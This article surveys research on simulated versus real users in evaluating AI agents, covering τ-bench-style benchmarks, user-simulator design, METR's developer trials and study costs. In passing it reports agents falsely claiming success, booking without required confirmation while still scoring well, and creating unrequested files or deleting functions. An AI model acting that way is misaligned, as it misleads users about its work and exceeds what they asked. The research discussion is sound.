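# Simulated Users and Real Users in Studies of Human-Agent Collaboration: What Simulation Finds and Misses About Agent Failures

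## Agents, their users and the stand-ins for them

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools. It searches, edits files or runs code, checks the result, and chooses the next step, sometimes for an hour at a stretch. Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) note in *Sharp Tools* that the term has no settled definition, though one they quote is based on this same loop of action and feedback. Most agents work for a user, who has some of the information the agent needs, corrects its mistakes and decides when the work is done.

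Studies with human participants are slow and expensive, so researchers who want to know how agents behave with users usually have a second language model play the user. This also makes experiments easier to repeat, but an agent that fails or succeeds with a simulated user may not do the same with a real one.

### A trip to Lisbon

Suppose a woman asks an agent to plan four days in Lisbon in May. She doesn't mention money. The agent searches for flights and hotels, writes an itinerary into a document they can both edit, and reports that the plan is ready. The hotel costs 310 euros a night. She writes back that she has 900 euros for the whole trip. The agent finds a cheaper hotel but leaves a 140-euro dinner in the plan, so she deletes the dinner herself and closes the window.

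A session is the full record of this joint work, including her messages, the agent's searches and edits, and the results. Real sessions can run much longer than this one. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions between software developers and coding agents. Dividing their totals by the number of sessions gives an average of roughly 13 developer messages and more than 100 agent tool calls per session.

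Her message about the 900 euros is pushback, which is when a user corrects, objects to or rejects what the agent did. Deleting the dinner was also pushback, although she made that correction without comment. The agent contributed to the problem by starting to plan without asking what she could spend. Doing that once is a slip, but doing it in session after session is a failure mode, a recurring way in which an agent's behaviour harms the joint work.

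The woman is a real user, a person who works with the agent. A simulated user is a program that takes her part, now usually a language model with a goal that the agent cannot see. To rebuild the Lisbon session, a researcher would give that model a short brief (four days, May, 900 euros) and give the agent only the opening request. The budget is then hidden information, which the agent can get by asking or by waiting until the user complains. Shao, Samuel and colleagues (2024) hid budget limits this way in the travel-planning tasks of *Collaborative Gym*.

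### What a test of the agent alone leaves out

Many well-known agent benchmarks do not include a user. SWE-bench, for example, gives a coding agent a problem that developers of a public project reported and fixed, and checks whether the agent can fix it too. Kumar and colleagues list several such benchmarks and observe that they all measure what the agent does alone.

A designer who turns the Lisbon trip into a test of that sort has to decide whether to state the 900-euro budget in the task. If the task states it, the agent has nothing to ask about and the failure cannot occur. If the task omits it, the grader must either ignore money or fail the agent over a fact it had no way to learn. An agent that would have asked about the budget therefore gets the same mark as one that would not. Making the task harder does not fix this, because the failure lies in how information passes between user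 and agent, and the test has no user.

In *Position*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) make a related complaint about scoring. Coding benchmarks commonly report pass@k, which records whether at least one of k attempts at a task passes its tests. This pass-or-fail result leaves out how the agent and user came to understand each other, or failed to. They say it misses problems such as the "clarification spiral", in which the agent starts work without inferring unstated constraints, guesses wrong, has its result rejected, and then misunderstands the new instructions too. They argue for this view but don't measure how common the spiral is.

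The evidence that the underlying problem exists is better. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines 20,574 logged sessions for breakdowns. In one example, a developer who wanted explicit page controls asked for pagination, and the agent built a page that keeps loading as the reader scrolls. Code like that can run perfectly well and be wrong only because it isn't what the developer had in mind.

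A reader can catch a false claim of success in a solo run by comparing the agent's closing report with what the agent did. But the reader can't tell from the run whether the claim would have fooled a user, or how much work it would have created for them.

### Playing the user and judging the agent

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two jobs that a simulated user may do. The simulated user may produce the user's turns, which include making the opening request, answering questions and objecting to a suggested hotel. It may also judge the result, for instance by rating the finished plan or saying whether the agent completed the task.

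A researcher can use one system to play the user and another to judge success. In τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, a language model plays the customer, and a program checks whether the agent succeeded by comparing the final state of a database with the correct state. Similarly, a few lines of code could add up the prices in the Lisbon plan.

A simulator's skill at rating conversations as people would is poor evidence that it behaves as they would. Zhou, Sun and colleagues scored simulators from 0 to 100 on how closely they matched people, separately for behaviour and for ratings of conversations. Of the sixteen simulators in their main comparison, Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, came closest to people's ratings, with 78.3. Its lead was small, since most of the others scored between 72 and 77. It came last in communication style, which includes politeness and message length,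 with 22.1.

The jobs overlap in the decision to stop. A user who accepts the plan ends the session, so poor judgement changes the conversation itself. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, warn of a simulated user that sounds natural while it approves broken work. Such a user scores the agent too generously and also withholds corrections that a weak agent might have handled badly, so the study never captures those responses.

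### Three ways of getting evidence from people

To find out what a simulator gets wrong, researchers need sessions with real users. "Real" covers some quite different arrangements, though.

In the most controlled studies with real people, participants play an assigned role. Zhou, Sun and colleagues had 451 participants act as airline and retail customers, working from the task instructions of τ-bench. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran a similar study with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, each of whom got four shopping-support tasks from a pool of eighteen. The advantage of role-play is that the person and the simulated user work towards the same goal with the same agent, so a difference in outcome points to a difference in the user. Its weakness is that participants have no personal stake in the result, because they aren't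 really waiting for a refund.

People who role-play as customers can also make a mistake that real customers can't, which is failing to follow their instructions. Seshadri and colleagues traced 45 failed human sessions and 45 failed simulated ones by hand, and blamed the user alone in 62.2% of the human sessions and 40.0% of the simulated ones. They attributed the human figure to ambiguity, misunderstanding and partial compliance. Some of that surely happens in real shops. But partial compliance means not doing everything on the instruction sheet, and a customer with her own errand has no instruction sheet. The woman planning the Lisbon trip can hardly misread the 900 euros, although she can change her mind about them.

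Watching people do their own task removes that problem. Kumar and colleagues observed 19 professional developers who used an agent on 33 open issues in projects to which they had already contributed code. These people knew the software and had some reason to want it fixed. Shao and colleagues likewise looked for participants with a current need or relevant expertise. Observation has its own drawbacks. The developers thought aloud on a video call while they controlled the researcher's computer remotely. The researchers asked them to do everything except small manual changes through the agent, because some people in the pilot had switched to editing by hand and never gone back to it. The rule is understandable for a one-hour session, but it means that the study cannot measure how often developers give up on an agent, which may be the most obvious kind of failure.

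Logs of ordinary use record people working without a researcher present. The developers in *SWE-chat* had turned on a tool that records their sessions publicly, and then got on with their work. The stakes are real and the numbers large, but the developers chose to take part, and Baumann and colleagues describe them as early adopters who may not resemble other users. Logs also omit whatever happens outside them. Tang and colleagues count a breakdown only when the developer pushes back in the chat, so their figures miss developers who quietly reject the output or rewrite the code. They would also have missed the deleted dinner in Lisbon. Baumann and colleagues can recover part of this because their data link each session to the code that the developer finally saved. About 59% of what the agents wrote survived. This shows what was deleted, but not why. No log contains the same developer doing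 the same job again with a rival agent, so it is hard to compare agents fairly.

An older study gives an idea of how much the arrangement can matter. *Comparing Spoken Dialog Corpora Collected with Recruited Subjects versus Real Users* (Ai, Raux and colleagues, 2007) examined calls to an automated telephone line for bus times in Pittsburgh. It compared calls from 39 people, who were paid to come to a laboratory and call with set tasks, with 200 calls from the general public. By an automatic count, the system completed 80.7% of the recruited calls and 67% of the public ones. The public interrupted more and asked for help more often, while the paid callers talked more and seemed more patient. The system requested and confirmed information about equally often in both sets of calls.

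That is a gap of nearly fourteen points between two groups of people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues found a gap of about the same size between role-playing people, with whom the agent succeeded 63.6% of the time, and the most favourable simulators, with which it succeeded 77.8% of the time. The similar size is probably a coincidence, since a bus line from 2007 has little in common with a modern agent. But in both cases, the system did better with the stand-ins than with the people they represented. A simulator that matched role-players perfectly might still be quite inaccurate for customers who have a real problem.

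### Four things that may or may not carry over

A finding transfers if it also holds with real users instead of simulated ones, or in another kind of work. The findings at issue are which kinds of failure occur, how often each kind occurs, how often the agent succeeds, and which of several agents is best. An engineer looking for things to fix may only need to know which kinds of failure occur. A company choosing between two suppliers mostly cares which agent is better.

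An invented example shows how these can differ. A travel company tests two agents, A and B, in 100 sessions each with a simulated user, and then 100 sessions each with customers planning their own holidays.

| Sessions out of 100 | A, simulated | A, real | B, simulated | B, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful plan | 80 | 62 | 70 | 55 |
| Failed: over budget, agent never asked | 5 | 24 | 8 | 30 |
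| Failed: booked without confirmation | 12 | 6 | 18 | 9 |

A beats B in both settings, but their success rates are 18 and 15 points too high in simulation. Both kinds of failure occur with both sorts of user, but their relative frequency differs. In simulation, the unconfirmed booking is more than twice as common as the blown budget, while with real customers the blown budget is at least three times as common as the unconfirmed booking. A team with only the simulated results would start by fixing the smaller problem. The difference may be because the simulated user states its budget in the first message, while a customer would mention it only on seeing the price. Stating requirements early is known as front-loading, and it hides an agent's failure to ask about them.

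It can go the other way too. If A and B score 71 and 69 in simulation but 69 and 71 with customers, each success rate is off by a mere two points and the ranking is upside down. (With 100 sessions apiece, a two-point lead is well within chance anyway.)

Seshadri and colleagues sorted agent errors into four types and found all four with both simulated and human users. But missing or wrong information in the agent's answers affected 31.4% of simulated sessions, compared with 12.2% to 23.6% of sessions in the human groups. Shao and colleagues found that failure types fell into a broadly similar order of frequency in both settings, although teams with a real person always delivered a result and teams with a simulated one often didn't. How well a simulator ranks agents also seems to be separate from how closely it resembles real users. When Zhou, Hsu and colleagues compared six simulators on 351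 real sessions, the simulator that best reproduced a reference ranking of agents was not the one that behaved most like the users.

Applying results from one kind of work to another requires separate evidence. Zhou, Sun and colleagues found broadly similar gaps in airline and retail service, but caution that these may not extend to coding, where users have different expertise and the work is structured differently.

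## Why few studies observe people working with agents

Sessions with real users are the best check on simulated ones, but few studies collect them. The closest thing to a count comes from *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026), which screened 3,746 papers from 12 major software-engineering venues for evidence from developers about how AI coding assistants affect their work. Five papers qualified. Many of the others had nothing to do with AI assistants, so this isn't the share of AI research that involves people. But a wider search that included preprints and industry reports brought the total to only 45. Surveys were the most common method, and 34 of the 45 studies were one-off. The review also covers chatbots and code completion, so studies that observe people working with agents are even rarer.

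Meimandi, Aránguiz-Dias and colleagues (2025), in *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims*, reviewed 84 papers on evaluating agents in general. They report that 83% used technical measures such as accuracy, 30% used human-centred ones such as trust or usability, and 5% followed anything over time. The 30% is rough, because they also give 34% for academic papers and 57% for industry ones, and the overall figure can't be lower than both if every paper is one or the other. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, analysed 1,304 papers on agent benchmarks.

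Even research on human-agent collaboration often doesn't observe people working with agents. *Measuring the collaboration, not the agent* (2026) proposes measures of how well data analysts and agents work together, but tests these measures on a simulated analyst whose settings do not come from human data. In the human validation study for *HAS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for human-agent systems, four people reviewed 79 scenarios for realism and structure but did not play the user. *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) simulates whole teams, and its stated aim is to sharpen hypotheses before human studies, not to replace those studies.

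Human evaluation is also becoming less common in the neighbouring field of text generation, where it takes less time. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) found in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* that the share of text-generation papers with human evaluation fell from 51% to 43% between 2020 and 2025, while the share that used a language model as judge reached 46%. The people in those papers only rated finished text, which is much quicker than working with an agent for an hour.

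In their position paper *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) say that researchers can either run expensive human studies or use benchmarks that leave the person out, and have mostly chosen the benchmarks. They don't support this with a count of papers, but they do examine code changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench, using two language models to compare each change with the project's own fix. Both models found a difference in behaviour in 57% of cases. Such a difference need not be an error, because a bug report can leave several solutions open, but a developer might well care which one the agent picked.

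### What a session with a person costs

A study of coding agents needs participants who can program and, preferably, know the software. Researchers tend to recruit whoever they can reach. For *Exploring Human-AI Collaboration Using Mental Models of Early Adopters* (2025), an interview study, the researchers wrote to 18 people from an earlier survey of online communities and got one reply. Emails inside Microsoft and referrals produced 13 participants. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) includes observations of 13 experienced developers, 12 of whom the researchers found through their networks. Kumar and colleagues recruited 19 developers from their own company, while another 26 declined or ignored the invitation. People who sign up may still not take part. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026), a five-day field study, 29 developers qualified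 but only 15 actively used the tool.

Students are easier to find than experienced developers, and cheaper. Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025) recruited 20 students through university mailing lists for *Code with Me or for Me?*, which compared an agent with a copilot, an assistant that suggests code but leaves most actions to the programmer. Each student got a $35 gift card for about 90 minutes of work. Experienced developers have been paid up to $150 an hour.

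Ethics review adds time to a study. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) puts the time for review, experiments and interpretation at weeks to months. Laboratory biology raises safety questions that coding does not, but software researchers need approval too. The researchers who studied 13 experienced developers obtained it before starting.

The code itself is another obstacle, because it often belongs to an employer. Kumar and colleagues used only open-source projects, partly because participants might not be allowed to show proprietary code to a researcher or send it to an AI company. Privacy also limits what researchers can publish. In *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2026), Chen, Malhotra and colleagues studied sessions on a public coding platform, but they can release only anonymised features of the sessions, not the code. Another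 team can use these features to redo the statistics, but can't read a session to check whether the agent misunderstood the user.

Researchers also have to review the recordings. In the student study, the agent's web application kept its own log, but participants had to record their screens for the copilot half. Twenty people at 40 minutes each makes more than 13 hours of video, and the researchers picked out the key interactions by hand.

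A session with a person can't be run again under the same conditions. Someone who has fixed a bug knows the fix, so repeating the task with a second agent would mostly test their memory. Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues gave each participant the same type of task with each of two tools, and adjusted statistically for differences between the problems.

An agent may be out of date by the time a study of people working with it is published. The student study took place in April and May 2025 with Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Chen's next study, with Malhotra and other colleagues, already used Claude Sonnet 4. Benchmark scores go out of date just as fast, but you can update them just by running the benchmark on the new model.

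### METR's developer trials

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has described how such a study can go wrong. In its first trial, which ran from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Six months later, METR (2026) announced that the new data gave an unreliable signal, mainly because more developers now refused to take part rather than work without AI. Of the participants surveyed, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid having to do them without AI. One said they avoided issues that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. Another completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without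 AI.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder, though METR attributes more of the difficulty to developers' rising expectations of AI. The timings were also doubtful, because some participants worked on something else while an agent ran and found it hard to say how long the original task had taken.

The ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new ones took 4% less, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR thinks the true gains are probably larger, because the trial lacked the people and tasks that stood to gain most. That is plausible, but it means the trial could not measure the effect it was designed to measure.

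A study that compares two agents might largely avoid the worst of these problems, because nobody in it would have to give up AI. But a developer who prefers one agent could still hold back tasks that might be assigned to the other one, and it would be just as hard to time people who do other work while they wait for an agent.

METR's possible remedies have drawbacks. Shorter, more intensive experiments might need higher pay. Fixed tasks would stop developers from choosing which tasks to submit, but the developers would no longer be doing their own work. If each developer were assigned to one condition throughout, developers would hold back fewer tasks, but there would be more refusals and less statistical power.

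Cheaper substitutes for observing people have not worked very well so far. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used a language model to estimate, from 5,305 transcripts from seven staff members, how long each job would have taken by hand. The estimated time savings ranged from a factor of about 1.5 to about 13. In a METR questionnaire published in May 2026, respondents thought AI had doubled the value of their work. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew that such impressions had differed greatly from measured results before.

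### How many sessions a comparison needs

Suppose that agent A succeeds in 60% of sessions and agent B in 65%. A researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference (80% power), and accepts a 5% risk of announcing a difference between two agents that are equally good. The number of independent sessions needed for each agent is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

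where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% power. The term in square brackets is 0.24 + 0.2275, and the squared gap is 0.0025. That gives about 1,470 sessions per agent, or 2,940 in all. If each took an hour and paid METR's lower rate of $50, the participants alone would cost about $147,000.

In the study of 20 students, participants solved 60% of tasks correctly with the agent and 25% with the copilot, with standard errors of 11 and 10 points. The standard error of the difference is about 15 points, so the 35-point gap was statistically significant, but a gap of less than roughly 29 points would not have been. A five-point gap between two agents would have been too small to detect.

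The 1,470 sessions also have to be independent, and four sessions with one person provide less information than single sessions with four people. The usual correction multiplies the total by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of sessions per person and r is the correlation between sessions with the same person. With four sessions per person and a modest correlation of 0.1, each agent needs about 1,900 sessions.

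Pairing brings it down. If both agents attempt the same tasks, the tasks on which both succeed or both fail do nothing to separate them. Call the share of tasks on which only one agent succeeds d. The number of tasks needed is then about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [d − (p₁ − p₂)²] / (p₁ − p₂)²

If the two agents' results are unrelated, d is 0.47 and the study again needs 1,470 tasks. If exactly one of the two agents succeeds on 20% of tasks, the study needs only about 620 tasks, or 1,240 sessions. Pairing sessions this way is easy with simulated users. With real users, two different people usually have to do the two halves of each pair, and the differences between them make the reduction in sessions smaller.

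### Benchmarks without users

Research habits, as well as cost, discourage studies of people working with agents. As Chen, Malhotra and colleagues note, most agent benchmarks assume full automation, so a team that spends months teaching its agent to ask better questions gets no credit for it.

Leaderboards, the public tables that rank agents by score, further encourage researchers to test agents without people. Each new agent must be tested under the same conditions as the earlier ones. A program can easily rerun the same tasks and check the answers, but researchers cannot reassemble last year's participants, and a new group may produce different scores for reasons unrelated to the agent. According to Meimandi and colleagues, 72% of technical measures referred to formal benchmarks, while only 18% of human-centred measures used a validated instrument.

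Some researchers would defend this division of labour, arguing that model builders should improve capabilities and leave users to the companies that make products. Wang and colleagues respond by citing the step from GPT-3 to ChatGPT, in which training on human preferences turned a research model into a popular chatbot. That is only one example, and preferences between replies are much easier to collect than data from hours of joint work. Chen, Malhotra and colleagues have more direct evidence that benchmark results can differ from user preferences. GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 on six of seven benchmarks, but users preferred Claude Sonnet 4 on four of the seven task subsets in the study.

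### What small studies and logs can do

A study far too small to rank agents can still reveal how they fail. If a failure mode occurs in 10% of sessions, the chance of seeing it at least once in 33 independent sessions is 1 − 0.9³³, or about 97%. The chance is about 82% for a failure mode that occurs in 5% of sessions, and only 28% for one that occurs in 1%. But a study of this size can't estimate frequency precisely, since three occurrences in 33 sessions are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 24%.

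Observing 20 students, for example, was enough to show that agents sometimes do more than the user wanted. One student had not expected the agent to create ten new files of more than a thousand lines each, and another asked the agent whether it had deleted most of the functions in a file, and why. Engineers can see that these problems are worth fixing without knowing exactly how often they happen.

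Logs of ordinary use have made evidence from real users much more plentiful in 2026. The collections of Baumann and colleagues and of Tang and colleagues each contain many thousands of sessions. But these sessions are uncontrolled. Developers choose their own agents and tasks, so an agent that people trust with harder tasks may look worse than it is.

A company that runs a platform can regain some experimental control by giving different users different versions of an agent. Chen, Malhotra and colleagues did this across more than 36,000 sessions with 15,000 users. Switching the underlying model changed satisfaction by 6% to 8%, while changes to planning or memory changed it by less than 3%. Users rated only about 5% of sessions, so the researchers trained a model to predict the missing ratings and used the real ones to correct its errors. This narrowed the confidence intervals by about 40%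 on average, about as much as nearly tripling the number of ratings would have. The correction assumes that rated and unrated sessions are alike, which was mostly true, although users had sent more messages in the sessions they rated.

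## How a simulated user is built and run

Many benchmarks with simulated users follow *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), in which a language model plays a customer. *τ-bench* tested agents on 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. *T1-Bench* (2026) pairs a simulated customer with a tool-using agent in much the same way.

### From the task to the last message

Each τ-bench task is designed around exactly one correct final state of the company's database, so that a program can check the result. In one task, a customer called Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop's rules don't allow both a return and an exchange on one order, so her instructions include a preference for whichever saves more money. Without that preference, the simulated customer might choose differently from one run to the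 next, and no single final state would be correct.

Yao and colleagues looked for such gaps by running each draft task with a GPT-4 Turbo agent and reading the session, then rewrote the instructions. They acknowledge that fitting the tasks to one agent may introduce some bias.

The finished instructions go into the prompt of the model that plays the customer and are hidden from the agent. The agent has the company's policy and tools to read or change the database. On each turn, the customer model receives the conversation so far and writes the next message. The agent then calls a tool or replies. The session ends when the customer model writes a stop marker or the agent has taken 30 actions.

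In an invented example task, a customer wants to exchange a kettle for a larger one if the larger one costs at most $20 more, and otherwise wants to return it. The larger kettle costs $35 more, so the correct end state contains a return and no exchange.

| Step | What the simulated customer sees | What the agent sees |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first message | Its instructions, including the $20 limit | The shop's policy and its tools |
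| The customer asks for a larger kettle and gives a name and postcode | Its own message | The message, which doesn't mention the limit |
| The agent looks up the order and the other kettles | Nothing | The order and the $35 difference |
| The agent mentions the $35 and asks whether to go ahead | A price above its limit | Its own question |
| The customer refuses and asks to return the kettle | Its own message | The refusal and the new request |
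| The agent describes the refund, gets a yes and records the return | The agent's messages, but not the database | The updated order |
| The customer writes the stop marker | The whole conversation | The whole conversation and all tool results |

### What the score counts

The score for a session is

r = r_action × r_output

where r_action is 1 if the final database matches the correct one, and r_output is 1 if the agent's messages contain every required piece of information. Otherwise each is 0, so an agent has to get both right. Mei Davis, for instance, wants to know how much she could save each way, and the program searches the agent's messages for 54.04 and 41.64.

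Suppose the agent handling the kettle return had recorded it without first describing it to the user and getting a yes. The shop's policy forbids this, but the database would look the same and the agent would still score 1. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which means that an agent can score well on τ-bench while habitually acting without confirmation.

The simulated customer's wording varies between runs, so repeating a task also tests the agent's reliability. Reliability is measured by pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, whereas the coding measure pass@k requires only one success. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs, the estimate of pass^k for that task is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With three successes in four runs, pass^1 is 0.75 and pass^2 is 3/6, or 0.5, while pass@2 is 1 because any two of the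 four runs include a success. GPT-4o, the best agent in the original tests, succeeded in about 61% of retail attempts, but its pass^8 was below 25%.

The simulated user can also cause a failure. Yao and colleagues read 40 failed retail sessions and traced four to typos or ambiguities in the customer's instructions and the other 36 to the agent. In one example, the customer model approved a lamp that the agent recommended without checking its features. They argue that real customers also vary in skill and that agents should cope. This is reasonable only if the simulator approves bad work about as often as real customers do.

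### Agendas, before language models

Researchers simulated users long before a model could improvise a customer's side of a conversation. Balog and Zhai (2023), in *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems*, describe the widely used agenda-based simulator, which Schatzmann and colleagues introduced in 2007. Its state at time t is

s_t = (A_t, G_t)

where G is the user's goal and A is the agenda. The goal might be a cheap restaurant in the centre, plus its phone number. The agenda is a stack, a list that the program works through from the top. At the start it contains an "inform" act for each constraint and a "request" act for each thing the user wants to know, with a "bye" at the bottom. On each turn, the program takes one or more acts off the top. If the system asks about cuisine, the program puts an answer on top of the stack. In a version for testing recommender systems,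 Zhang and Balog (2020), in *Evaluating Conversational Recommender Systems via User Simulation*, end the dialogue when the agenda is empty.

*A User Simulator for Task-Completion Dialogues* (2016) applied the method to cinema bookings. Every goal had to include a film, theatre, date, start time and number of people, and the system being tested knew none of these in advance.

With an agenda, researchers can see exactly why the simulated user did something, but the user can do only what the designer foresaw. Balog and Zhai object to the common label "rule-based" because the framework allows for probabilities, but any random choice is still limited to the acts the designer foresaw. Some of these simulators don't use ordinary language. Bernard (2024), in *Leveraging User Simulation to Develop and Evaluate Conversational Information Access Agents*, notes that the one in the PyDial toolkit exchanges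 only structured meanings, so there is no wording for the system to misunderstand. *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018) named the gap between simulators and people as the major limitation of training dialogue systems this way.

Researchers have since returned to the agenda as a way to control language models. In *ARGUS* (2026), the model first updates a stack of things to do, then writes a reply based on it.

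### Keeping a language model to its instructions

A language model with a goal in its prompt is far more flexible than an agenda, but more likely to stray from its instructions. It may invent an order number, contradict its goal, or put everything it knows into the first message. For *τ²-Bench*, the successor to τ-bench, Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) had two annotators read each session in a sample. The annotators found mistakes by the simulated user in 47 of 100 airline sessions and 20 of 50 retail ones. Most of the mistakes were harmless, but some made the task impossible, in 13% of the airline sessions and 12% of the retail ones. An agent could therefore lose over a tenth of its score because of the simulated user's mistakes.

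To prevent some of this, their user prompt includes instructions not to make up information and to give a fact only when the agent asks for it, which should reduce front-loading if the model follows the instruction.

A program can enforce the rule instead. *UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) simulates a traveller whose preferences emerge gradually. The opening request covers the trip and what to book, such as a flight and a hotel. A language model sorts each of the agent's messages into one of four types. A specific question about something the traveller cares about gets an indirect answer. For example, a traveller who wants direct flights might mention a packed schedule. A specific question about anything else gets a stock reply that the traveller has no preference. A general question gets a stock complaint that it is too vague, and ordinary conversation gets a neutral response.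 After three consecutive turns without a successful question, the traveller volunteers a preference at random.

For each part of the trip, such as the flight or hotel, the agent scores 1 for choosing the cheapest option that meets all the preferences, 0.8 for another suitable option and 0 for anything else. These scores are then averaged. Among the mid-2025 models in the test, Claude Sonnet 4 learned the most preferences (34%, including those the user volunteered), but GPT-4o had the highest score, 0.329 against Claude's 0.307. In a second version, agents could submit several options and have the best one counted. GPT-4o raised its score to 0.710 by guessing more, although the share of preferences it learned fell from 27% to 15%.

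The rules partly cause the low shares, though. The sorting prompt gives "Do you have any preferences for the car?" as an example of a question that is too vague, but most people would just answer it. *UserRL* (2025) reuses the same traveller to train agents, which could learn to ask people about one detail after another when a single open question would have been enough.

### A user who can press the buttons

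In τ-bench the simulated customer can only talk, but someone with a broken phone also has to try fixes on it. Barres and colleagues added a telecom domain in which the simulated user has 30 tools for checking and changing a mock phone, and the agent has 13 tools for the phone company's records. They model this shared control as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, in which two players act on a shared state, each sees only part of it, and a single reward depends on the result.

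In one task, the phone is in airplane mode and its SIM card is loose, but the user model's instructions say only that the phone has shown "No Service" for hours. When the agent asks about airplane mode, the user model calls a tool to read the phone's status and reports the result. It turns airplane mode off when the agent tells it to, but the phone still has no signal. After another check, it reseats the SIM card, which restores service. The agent learns the phone's status only through the user model's messages. The task counts as solved if the phone is connected at the end.

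The designers wrote each fault as a set of functions that create it, fix it and check that it is gone. They combined faults to produce 2,285 tasks and chose 114 of them.

The simulated user made mistakes in only 8 of 50 telecom sessions, and 3 of these made the task impossible. The error rate is probably low because the phone supplies facts that the model would otherwise have to remember or invent. But the prompt forbids the user to touch the phone unless the agent asks, and allows only one action at a time. A real customer may well have restarted the phone twice before calling, and changed a few settings without mentioning it.

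Shared control also makes it possible to measure how much worse an agent does when it has to work through a user. Barres and colleagues gave the agent a written summary of the problem and let it operate the phone itself. When it had to guide a user instead, the success rate was 18 percentage points lower for GPT-4.1 and 25 points lower for o4-mini. Users made serious mistakes in 6% of the sessions they checked, too few to explain the whole drop. Most of it probably comes from the difficulty of giving instructions and interpreting the answers.

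### Impatient, vague and talkative users

A persona is a description of the user that goes into the prompt. τ²-bench has an easy one, a patient 41-year-old office administrator, and a hard one, a 64-year-old retired librarian who worries that rebooting her phone will delete her photos. Agents did better with the administrator than with the librarian. Surprisingly, they did about as badly with no persona as with the librarian, or worse. But τ²-bench randomly assigned only one persona to each task, so the three groups of users had different problems to solve, which may explain some of the differences.

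*AgentWorld* (2026) gives each simulated user a score on each of five standard personality dimensions, plus optional traits such as patience, where 0.2 is low. The program turns the scores into words, so agreeableness below 0.2 becomes "competitive, skeptical, challenging". The scores are less precise than they look, because a model may play every user described this way as the same caricature, or mention the trait without acting on it. *AgentPersonaBench* (2026) tests for the second problem by giving a model a long profile and an everyday errand in which one trait should affect what the model does, but the task never mentions that trait.

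Researchers can also program the behaviour itself. Shim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, added four kinds of difficult behaviour to the τ-bench customer:

- It requests things the agent's tools can't do, such as choosing a window seat on a train.
- It chats about unrelated subjects and complains if the agent ignores them.
- It gets angry when the agent reports a failure, or takes too long after receiving all the information. Each new trigger makes an outburst more likely, and after the first one the user stays cynical.
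- It sends very short messages, or ones that break off halfway.

State-of-the-art agents did significantly worse with these users. They used tools poorly when users made impossible requests or sent incomplete messages, and they had trouble managing the conversation when users were chatty or angry.

To make sure these failures could be attributed to the agent, Shim and colleagues split each goal into separate facts and tracked which ones the simulated user had stated. The user couldn't leave until it had stated them all, and the researchers reran any session in which a fact was still missing. So even the rudest of these customers eventually provides everything the agent needs, while real people can forget things or give up and leave.

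### Why a good assistant makes an odd user

Developers train assistants to give full, well-organised answers and to go along with what the other person wants, but users tend to write as little as they can, leave things out, and stop when they have what they came for. So a prompt that tells an assistant to act like a user has to counteract the assistant's training.

Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, tested how well a model stays in the role of a user. In one test, the simulated user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant says it isn't sure and asks the user for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, avoided answering its own question only 39% of the time. In another test, the assistant suggests a different subject, and GPT-4o kept to its original question 71% of the time. When tested on recognising that real users had ended their conversations, it scored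 1.4 out of 100 on a measure that combines missed and false endings. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations*, avoided this problem by asking the model after every reply whether it wanted to stop. Their simulated users still tended to request a whole plan at once, while people went step by step.

To address this, Naous and colleagues trained a model, UserLM, on the human side of about 344,000 conversations with ChatGPT. For each conversation, GPT-4o wrote a short summary of what the user wanted. UserLM learned to use this summary and any conversation so far to write the user's next message or a marker that ends the conversation. The summaries leave out details on purpose, because a model with every detail in its prompt mostly repeats them. The larger, 8-billion-parameter version scored 94% and 95% on the first two tests and 63.5 on endings.

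The assistant's results depended heavily on which model played the user. On 65 coding and maths tasks, a GPT-4o assistant scored 74.6% when GPT-4o also played the user and 57.4% when UserLM did. Naous and colleagues regard the lower score as more realistic. They may be right, but they have no human success rate for these tasks to compare it with. UserLM also revealed somewhat less of the necessary information than the other simulators, and it often added demands that weren't in the task, such as a particular function name. Real users do both, but if UserLM does them too often, 57.4% underestimates how well the assistant would do with real users.

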